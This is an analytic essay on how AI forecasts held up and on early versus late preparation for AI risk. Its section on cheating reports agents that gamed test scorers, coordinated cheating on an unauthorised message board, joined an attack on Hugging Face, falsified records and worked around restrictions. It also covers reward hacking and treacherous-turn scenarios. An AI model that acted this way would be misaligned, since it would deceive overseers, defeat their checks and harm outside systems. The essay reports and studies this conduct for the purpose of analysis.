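Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skill and effort that go into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. If people supply all the effort and R stays the same, intelligence rises at a steady rate. If the system does the work itself, O grows with I, and the rise becomes exponential. Bostrom was describing the rise from roughly human level to far beyond it, so several years of gradual progress below that level do not refute him. METR estimated in November that AI was already speeding up one company's research. One would expect this from his equation at the start of such a rise,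 but the estimate cannot show how fast the rest will be.

Some early expectations about AI's form were good. Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out that the first AI might take years of research but later ones would need only more hardware, because software can be copied. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem are a fair example of such copying. In 2001, Yudkowsky described programmers answering an AI's questions about real and hypothetical decisions while it generalised from their answers. Companies now use human ratings in a similar way, although he expected a carefully designed goal system underneath.

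### Does a model that understands people refute the early arguments?

Yudkowsky mentions a story that a sceptic might tell, in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the whole solar system into computers, killing everyone. He did not predict this himself, and thought that an AI which fully understood how people judge such things might not need any special restrictions. AI produced a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such disaster, but this is weak evidence against the story because that AI had no power to rearrange planets.

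Later MIRI writing often used stories of this kind. In one, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and she leaves it in a way he would never have wanted. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

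In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made part of this worry look mistaken. An assistant can fail its employer because the instructions leave out something important, or because it does not want to follow them. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that the first was proving fairly easy. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and when asked which outcomes were good or bad, it answered about as well as an average person.

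He distinguished between an AI that understands human values privately and one that states them when asked. The first might lie or keep silent, while designers could in principle use the second's answers as the target for another system. He did not accuse MIRI of believing that AI would fail to understand people.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always thought the hard part would be getting a superintelligence to pursue what people would approve of, not getting it to predict what that was. Human wishes are complicated, so an AI can end up with slightly wrong preferences in many ways, even if it can describe the right ones well. When a reader suggested that "ask GPT what's good" was now a very short description of human values, a critic answered that an instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever picks up is just as short but doesn't solve the problem.

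The old texts support each of them on a different point. In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished building an AI that can learn to be friendly from building one that wants to learn it, and he called the second problem the one unique to his field. This matches his memory of what he had argued. But he also wrote that the first problem was probably harder in absolute terms, and that people would have to solve it before any AI was intelligent enough to be dangerous. He seems not to have expected a long period in which AI grasped human values well but was still too weak to take over.

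Rob Bensinger, another member of MIRI's staff, has accepted part of this. Barnett quotes him as writing that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be so good at language before it could match people in general science. Barnett also quotes a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Anyone who believed that would have seen little point in planning to use language models for safety work, because they would have expected no time to use them.

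The remaining question is whether it helps that AI systems acquired language early. One participant in the debate suggested that developers could make the systems reason in text that people can read, and METR's June findings suggest that this has some value. MIRI's defenders see it as a small gain compared with the problem of preferences.

Barnett was right that the broom is a poor analogy for today's assistants, which seldom cause damage by taking an instruction too literally. His argument does not address the second problem, as he acknowledged. Some readers questioned whether anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences without sharing them. Another thought that current models do care about people's wishes, but that the real test is whether they will still care when they are much more capable and under much more pressure. In 2026, companies and investigators began to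 report how models behaved under pressure.

### Cheating on the score

Yudkowsky's 2001 text covers "wireheading", in which an AI tampers with whatever measures its success instead of succeeding. Bostrom gave the example of an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor and which does so by turning the sponsor into a "grinning idiot". If the AI were too weak to get away with this, it might hide the idea until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

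A small real case followed in 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, applied the idea to chatbots. In his scenario for 2024, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations and it starts "blatantly stalling". The company notices and changes the reward, and the problem goes away.

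The cause lies in how companies train agents. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard programming problem. Five solve it, ten pass the automatic test without solving it, and the rest fail. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in all 15 passing attempts, even though two thirds of them were tricks. A better test would help, but the harder the task, the fewer real solutions there are to reinforce alongside the tricks.

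METR found that by 2026, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

The largest known incident came a month later. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised what they found:

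- About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat.
- About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.
- In more than 7% of the records, agents had deliberately made the record show something false, although the examples investigators saw were obvious trial runs.
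- The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of their effort went into fooling the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would fail them for obvious cheating.

The agent that set up the message board had first concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. It therefore had some idea of what its makers would count as legitimate, and it went ahead anyway. This is closer to MIRI's worry about preferences than to the broom. It is also some way from a treacherous turn, because the agents were trying to do well on a test, and what they sought from Hugging Face was mostly for that purpose. The investigators looked at only one week and mainly at one unreleased model, so these figures may not be typical of the models people use.

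The cases Anthropic has reported resemble one another. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The next month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

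The early writers therefore predicted the behaviour better than the setting. They imagined one very powerful system pursuing a fixed goal, but these cases involved large groups of limited agents with habits learned in training. Kokotajlo's 2021 story got the setting nearly right, but it made the fault easy to correct, and developers have still not eliminated it ten years after the boat race.

### How good was the forecast for 2026?

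Kokotajlo's essay is the best test of whether anyone could predict the form of today's AI a few years ahead. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, then assumed that this had happened and described 2023, and so on.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader found 35 checkable claims about 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour grading them on Arb's scale. Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The overall rate of 54% was higher than Asimov's 44%, but Asimov was predicting about 36 years ahead. The grader also had to turn remarks such as "The hype is building" into predictions, which left a lot of room for judgement.

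Kokotajlo went through the whole essay in an interview with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The main results are these:

| Claim | Year in the story | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue repays the cost of training within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | 2024 | About right |
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
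| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Early: it happened in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
| Agents acquire their skills by playing many games | 2025–26 | Wrong |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Right |
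| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Right, and if anything too low |
| AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate territories | 2026 | Wrong, as far as anyone can see |

Kokotajlo's forecast is most impressive for getting the order of events right. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes-to-self" while working through a problem, and then to work in groups that he called bureaucracies. Developers now call the notes chain of thought and the groups agent frameworks. He told Collier that each development seemed the obvious next step from the technology of 2021, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

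He was wrong about how the agents would learn. In the 2010s researchers had trained programs to play games at a superhuman level, so he expected companies to train language models on many games, including Diplomacy. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He also thought an assistant would play video games with its owner. Processing that much video proved very expensive, and he admitted he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. A planner who accepted the forecast would have expected the right product but watched the wrong training methods for signs of it.

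The forecast about propaganda was further off. In the story, companies and campaigns train AI to shift people's opinions, and by 2026 Western liberals, Western conservatives, China and Russia each have their own part of the internet. Kokotajlo now thinks he extended a trend of technology companies openly policing political speech, and that the trend reversed. It is also difficult to measure whether a model has changed someone's mind, which a company would need to do to train it to persuade. Collier added that models from different companies and countries give rather similar answers to many political questions, probably because they learn from similar text. Kokotajlo still has "huge error bars" on the subject, because people who run covert campaigns do not publish their results.

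The grader thought the technical claims were more accurate than the claims about society, a pattern Wise also found in much older forecasts. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, but the joke overstates Kokotajlo's accuracy.

Kokotajlo said the credit his forecasting record should lend to his later, more alarming work is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He thinks that *AI 2027* looked fewer years ahead than his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, but through more technological changes, each of which could go differently. The 2021 forecast also had a part that nobody graded, a draft chapter for 2027 in which AI takes over. He explained in a later note that he had stopped writing it because it was difficult. Readers who found the published years plausible may not have realised that he thought they led to an AI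 takeover.

### The flood of election fakes

Many people shared Kokotajlo's fear of AI propaganda and expected it to come true in 2024, when about half of the world's population lived in countries with national elections. In January the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

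In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked this fear against 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, which the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world. They judged that half were not intended to deceive. For example, a candidate who had lost his voice used a copy of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing each of the deceptive cases without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the videos in the collection turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

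Their explanation was that a lack of false material had never limited the influence of misinformation. People who want to believe something will accept a crude fake, or a real picture with a false caption, and better fakes do little to persuade anyone else.

The preparedness paradox probably explains little of the calm. Technology companies did promise in February 2024 to label and detect AI fakes, but if ordinary fakes were that cheap, blocking AI would not have stopped anyone determined to deceive. A stronger objection is that a magazine can collect only what somebody notices, so Kapoor and Narayanan's figures provide little evidence about floods of AI-written comments or messages in private groups.

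Later events fit their view fairly well. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video of a news bulletin showed candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with about 63% of the vote. One landslide can't show that such videos are harmless, since the same one might have mattered in a close race.

Organised campaigns have used AI in other ways. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian operations, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or reprinted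 nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written social media comments seemed to attract little notice. AI did some of the writing for an old kind of deception that still relied on people, institutions and publishers, so software that detects fake videos would have missed nearly all of it.

### A law written for a different kind of AI

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 reflected a guess about the form AI would take. It sorted systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring by governments, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams. For chatbots, the main requirement would be that people are told they are dealing with a machine.

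This made sense for the AI that companies were selling at the time, which was mostly software built for one purpose. When a bank bought a program to assess borrowers, both the bank and the developer knew what it was for. But a general-purpose model can mark an essay, write a program or explain a disease, and its developer may never learn how it is being used. Under the draft, the company that knew most about the model could have had few duties, while a small firm that built a hiring tool with it could have had many.

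National governments were already discussing general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The detailed rules came in a political agreement in December 2023. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training material and have a copyright policy. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

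These late additions have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk AI, which were central to the 2021 draft, were due to follow in August 2026, but the standards companies needed to comply were not ready. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties, the part of the law that best matched the original forecast, will therefore begin to apply more than six years after the Commission drafted them.

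The original approach of writing rules about uses still works when the technology changes but the uses stay the same. A person who is refused a loan has the same complaint whether the bank used a simple scoring program or a language model, and the rules on credit will cover both. Such rules work less well for an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test, because nobody intended that use.

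The newer rules also include a guess about the form AI would take. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of what Kokotajlo had forecast for the largest training run of 2024. Training computation was a convenient measure while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. It is less reliable now that they also get better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer. The lawmakers allowed for some of this by letting the Commission change the threshold, or put a model in the category for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it, without a new law.

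## Does poor foresight argue for waiting or for acting early?

People who agree that forecasts are poor can still disagree about when to start preparing. Some want to wait until they know what they are preparing for, while others want to start now because a danger might come soon if nobody can predict its timing.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to say what needs changing. By the time they know, jobs, buildings and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A government in 1900 could have planned its towns around the role it wanted cars to have, but it had little idea what harms cars would cause. By 1970 governments knew, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could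 hardly leave without a car.

The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much the same problem, applied to AI. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, which makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The experts point out that some risks of AI are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. The dilemma is mild for documented harms, because officials know roughly what they are regulating. It is much harder for a danger such as losing control of AI, because the disaster itself might be the first conclusive evidence.

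Collingridge's dilemma supports neither waiting nor acting early. The right time to act depends on how fast people learn about a technology and how fast they lose the power to change it, and those who favour waiting disagree with those who favour acting early about both.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for waiting ever since the debate about AI risk was small. His blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) starts with how people developed other broad kinds of technology, such as energy and transport. Many suppliers competed, abilities improved gradually, and people mostly dealt with problems as they appeared.

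If AI follows that pattern, Hanson expects it to harm people mainly through familiar roles, such as employer, supplier or soldier, and expects competition to limit the harm as it does now. A taxi firm would soon notice if its scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, and would replace it. An AI running a whole company or army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already live with the risk that managers or generals will seize control, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders.

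Robin Hanson argues that engineers have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how those systems did particular tasks, and that nobody has that detail far in advance. He adds that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put the burden of proof on people who want to spend early, since spending now leaves less to spend when the problem is clearer. He also said he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

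Hanson would change his mind if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", meaning that a few insights could suddenly put one team's system far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expected this. Hanson replies that progress is often lumpy in a narrow field, but the lumps average out over a broad one, and "mental tasks" is an even broader category than energy or transport. He doesn't mind a few people studying the sudden scenario in proportion to its small chance. He is puzzled that many experts reject that scenario and still want to work on controlling AI right away.

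The financial argument for waiting depends heavily on how long the wait is. At a 5% real return, $100 becomes about $265 in 20 years but only $116 in three. Someone who expects transformative AI around 2050 could gain a lot by saving, while someone who expects it in 2029 would gain very little.

Hanson's 2022 description of AI has held up fairly well. He wrote that leading systems were close to one another in ability and were improving gradually, and both are still roughly true. He also wrote that none seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup", which is less reassuring now that about 700 of OpenAI's agents have joined an attack on Hugging Face. That attack was far from a coup, and it is the kind of early sign he predicted. But it also weakens his case for waiting longer, because researchers now have some of the concrete detail about misbehaving AI that he said they lacked. Someone who agreed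 with Hanson in 2022 could therefore consistently favour spending more in 2026.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Hanson's argument rests on an idea that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out in 1974 while studying the development of natural areas. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, they should take an irreversible step only if its benefits exceed its costs by some margin. The added value of being able to decide later is called the option value of waiting.

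Suppose a plan costs $10 million, which can't be recovered. There is a 40% chance that the danger will take the form the plan fits, in which case the plan saves $30 million. Otherwise it saves nothing. Buying the plan now yields an average gain of 0.4 × 30 − 10, or $2 million. If officials will learn the danger's form within a year and still have time to act, they can wait and buy the plan only if it fits. The average gain is then 0.4 × (30 − 10), or $8 million, which is $6 million more than from buying now.

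Waiting is better in this example only if officials learn something during the year and can still buy at the end of it. If the opportunity might disappear before then, the $8 million shrinks in proportion to that chance, and buying now becomes better once the chance exceeds 75%.

It also matters which step people think is irreversible. For Hanson, it is spending money on research that may turn out to be useless, while for people who fear AI itself, it is building or releasing a dangerous system. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. In Arrow and Fisher's example, waiting meant leaving the valley alone, which is closer to holding back a technology than to putting off protection against it.

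*Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses option value to argue that governments should act early. It argues that because nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, governments should build the capacity to respond to many possibilities. The argument depends on there being a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, and on the claim that a technology so powerful and militarily important will inevitably need some government oversight. Someone who doubts either assumption has less reason to want governments to build that capacity.

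Delaying AI can do irreversible harm too. If advanced AI would bring better medicine, some people alive today would die while waiting for it. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines the timing from the point of view of people who already exist. It leaves out the effects on later generations, which Bostrom had planned to include and which might well change the answer.

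### Which work should come first

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more detailed answer in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about work to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. He compared people to someone nearsighted, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see clearly. A researcher might spend ten years on one way of making self-improving AI safer, then find that the problem lay in another part of AI or that other researchers would have solved it anyway.

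This favours doing specific research late. Ord thought four other effects favoured some kinds of work early:

- Changing direction: a movement that is training the wrong specialists loses less if it finds out sooner.
- Building skills: a person who learns something early can use it for longer.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Steps that must follow one another: extra researchers can't speed up a long chain of discoveries much if each one depends on the last.

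He was least sure about the last of these, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He also wanted some specific research done early, partly to find out whether a risk was real. Overall, he thought specific research in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He presented these guesses as no more than plausible.

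Much of the early work on AI safety assumed a kind of AI that nobody has built, which supports his point about nearsightedness. But his advice also depended on how far off advanced AI was. In 2014 he cited surveys in which the median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, leaving 25 to 35 years. By March 2026 his own median for transformative AI was 2038, leaving only 12. Recruits now have less time to recruit others, and researchers can see more of what they need to study. By his own reasoning, more of the effort should now go into specific problems.

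### Can people leave the problems to AI?

A newer argument for waiting is that AI itself will do the work. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, years spent searching for drugs by hand will make little lasting difference. Similarly, if people succeed in building superintelligence that does what they intend, they can ask it to solve their other problems, and if they fail, those other problems won't matter much.

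In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept the case for waiting on some problems. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, for example, because they expect it to come late. But they argue that we can't put off preparing for many others.

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and the more capable AI that came later would then belong to that group. Other problems can be solved only for a while. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted almost 60 years. A clever adviser also can't do much to speed up some tasks, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a bad leader whose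 term has years to run.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most original argument for acting early is that, before anyone knows which country will lead in superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on getting everything. Suppose the value a country places on resources grows with their square root, so that a fifth of the world's resources is worth about 45% as much as all of them. A guaranteed fifth is then worth more than twice as much as a one-in-five chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make a promise to share credible, and the promise would be worth little if the winner could break it.

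Much of the urgency in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" comes from its forecast that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. The paper estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5 times a year, and that the number of AIs each unit of computing power could run was growing about ten times a year. Together, these trends would make the AI workforce about 25 times larger each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper illustrates what this pace would mean for decisions by imagining the 20th century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

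A larger research workforce doesn't guarantee proportionally faster technological progress, because experiments and construction take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this and expect mathematics to speed up more than drug development. Their points about treaties and terms of office would still hold if progress were much slower, though they would be weaker.

A closing window for action is a reason to act early only if we know what to do. If diplomats write a bad space treaty in 2027, it might also last 60 years. European Union lawmakers started early on the AI Act, and their first draft set rules for the wrong kind of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for acting early is strongest where nearly everyone already agrees on the aim, such as stopping any small group from seizing a government.

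### A wide range of dates includes early ones

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that expert disagreement should lead people to take a wide range of dates seriously. His 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years. The gap between the AI Futures Project's dates and the expert panel's median of 2050 is a good reason for a range about that wide.

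Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to pick the most convenient date for the arrival of transformative AI, on the grounds that experts can't rule it out. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up. Ord thinks that probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude emergency measures will be left. In an August interview with Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, though he thought a later date more likely.

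Planning should also cover the possibility that transformative AI arrives later. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value, so it may still be worth writing. He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be doing too little to prepare for late arrival.

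The wide range of possible dates for transformative AI is a good reason to start preparing now rather than wait until experts agree on one. It is less helpful for deciding what to do in the meantime, because it also makes a plan designed for today's AI less likely to fit. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, using different technology, under politicians we can't yet identify.

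### The case against drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor, who examined the election fakes, don't object to preparing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people remain in control. They intend their policy advice to work even if they are wrong about some of this.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that officials can't simply compromise between its view and the fear of superintelligence, because protecting against one danger can worsen another. The paper uses "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control, for limiting powerful AI to a few companies. This might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. Spreading AI widely would reduce those two risks but might make a superintelligence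 harder to contain.

They also don't trust probabilities to settle the matter. An insurer can price a policy from thousands of similar car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no such past cases and no exact model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. They think it is wrong for a government to restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

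Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) calls a measure more "extraordinary" if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject all such measures, but want stronger reasons for them. They consider a voluntary scheme for testing models before release fairly mild, and say it could give defenders time to prepare.

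They doubt that nonproliferation would gain governments much time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. To gain more than a few months, a government would have to decide which models people may publish, and perhaps which research. The United States once tried something similar with encryption software, restricting exports and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

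*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that a technology's social effects are too unpredictable for officials to rely on "the false comfort of prediction". The record of past forecasts supports this claim. The guide favors resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than prediction.

They admit that resilience depends on legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others working together, which they think the US government is bad at coordinating. They also acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a while when the internet was new, and that teenagers brought down major websites. Society recovered from those attacks, but relying on recovery makes sense only if people can still learn from the first serious failure, and those who fear superintelligence don't expect that.

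The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges the argument about probabilities. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, with the middle half of forecasters on Metaculus putting the chance of one before 2050 between 16% and 40%, yet few people would tell governments to ignore the risk. The project thinks it is contradictory to say that people who are very uncertain should act as if they were sure of being safe. It compares this reasoning to that of some commentators in early March 2020, who thought a global Covid-19 epidemic depended on too many unproven assumptions to worry about.

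Covid-19 is a convenient example because the danger came. The project acknowledges this and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, when the feared danger never came. It also lists problems that people now wish they had tackled decades ago, including government debt, expensive housing and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. These problems are weaker comparisons because people could measure them as they grew and didn't have to foresee a new technology.

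The AI Futures Project is right that lack of a good base rate doesn't make a danger unlikely. But Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that and still hold that a vague probability is a poor reason to restrict people. The two sides agree on a good deal, including more openness from AI companies and protection for whistleblowers, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as perhaps "75% allies". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote together for Asterisk, identifies speed as their main difference. The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the world within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual economic growth that usually follows a new technology.

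### Comparing early and late preparation

A simple model shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of coming and would cost 1,000, in any unit. People can prepare in two ways:

- Early preparation costs 10 whether or not the danger comes. It prevents half the loss if it fits the form the danger takes, and nothing if it doesn't. The chance that it fits is q.
- Late preparation also costs 10, but people pay only if the danger comes. They can see the danger by then, so the work always fits, but they have little time and prevent only 10% of the loss.

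The expected cost of preparing early is 10 + 0.1 × (1,000 − 500q), or 110 − 50q. The expected cost of preparing late is 0.1 × (10 + 900), or 91. Preparing early is therefore cheaper when q is above 0.38. If late preparation could prevent 30% of the loss instead of 10%, its expected cost would fall to 71, and preparing early would be cheaper only if q were above 0.78.

People can also prepare early and then do the late work, so the choice is less stark than this comparison suggests. Suppose late work prevents its usual share of the remaining loss. With the 10% figure, doing both has an expected cost of 10 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × (1,000 − 500q)), or 101 − 45q. This is lower than the expected cost of late work alone when q is above 0.22.

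| Share of the loss that late work prevents | Expected cost of late work alone | Early work is better than late work if q is above | Adding early work to late work pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 71 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 41 | Never | 0.50 |

If late work prevents 30% of the loss, a preparation with a 40% chance of fitting the actual danger is a bad substitute for late work but a good addition to it. The prospect that people will handle the danger better later is therefore only a reason to keep some money for later. A sceptic who wants to spend nothing now has to argue that early work is very unlikely to fit, or that it does harm.

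The model can also represent Ord's advice. People could spend the early 10 on skills and organisation, rather than on a specific plan, and so raise the effect of late work from 10% to 30%. The expected cost is then 10 + 71 = 81, whatever form the danger takes. A specific plan followed by weak late work does better only if the plan has more than a 44% chance of fitting the danger.

The example so far assumes that early work costs money but does no harm. If it does harm equal to 20, adding it to late work that prevents 10% is worthwhile only when q is above 0.67. If the harm is more than 35, adding it is never worthwhile, even if the plan is certain to fit. A research grant does little harm, but a broad ban on a useful technology could easily do harm greater than 35.

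### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A calculation like this becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Suppose a danger has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and would cost 10¹⁵ units, and that early preparation would halve the loss if it fits the danger. The expected loss is a million, so spending 10 on preparation seems worthwhile if it has at least a 1-in-50,000 chance of fitting. But if the true probability is 1 in 10¹⁴, the expected loss is only 10, and halving it saves 5, so the preparation isn't worth 10 even if it is certain to fit. Nobody has evidence that can tell those two probabilities apart, so the answer depends on which one we guess.

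The same arithmetic can justify doing the opposite. If there is a two-in-a-billion chance that the preparation itself causes the disaster, it does more expected harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that people are uncertain even whether some measures would raise or lower the risk.

Some philosophers base the case for preventing human extinction on how many beings could live in the future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the expected number is so large that the best ways of improving the far future could do more good than distributing bednets against malaria. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that under a range of assumptions, a higher estimate of extinction risk tends to weaken the case for preventing extinction.

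The simplest version of this argument assumes that the risk is the same in every century. If it is one in six, humanity can expect to survive about 5 more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk adds one. If the risk is one in a hundred, humanity can expect to survive 99 more, and removing this century's risk again adds one. People who survive this century still face the same risk in the next, so there is less future to save when the risk is high.

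The gain is much larger if this century is unusually dangerous. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a thousand in every later century, removing the present risk raises the expected number of centuries from about 833 to 1,000. An argument based on such numbers therefore depends on a forecast of how safe the world will be centuries from now, and nobody has a record of success with such forecasts.

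None of this is a reason to dismiss a 10% chance of a catastrophe within the lifetime of people alive today. That risk would justify a good deal of preparation even without counting anyone in the far future. The warning applies to arguments that rely on a huge estimated benefit to make up for a tiny chance of success.

### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides differ most on how likely early work is to fit the danger that actually arrives, how fast that danger will arrive, how much people can still do if they start late, and how much harm the preparation itself does.

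The record suggests that how well early preparation fits the eventual problem depends on the kind of preparation. Britain's flu drugs did nothing against Covid-19, while research on a related coronavirus helped scientists design vaccines. Using a single value of q for all early preparation would hide that difference. Hanson mostly has in mind detailed plans for controlling AI, for which a low q is reasonable. MacAskill and Moorhouse include training officials and agreeing on limits to power, which could be useful with many kinds of AI.

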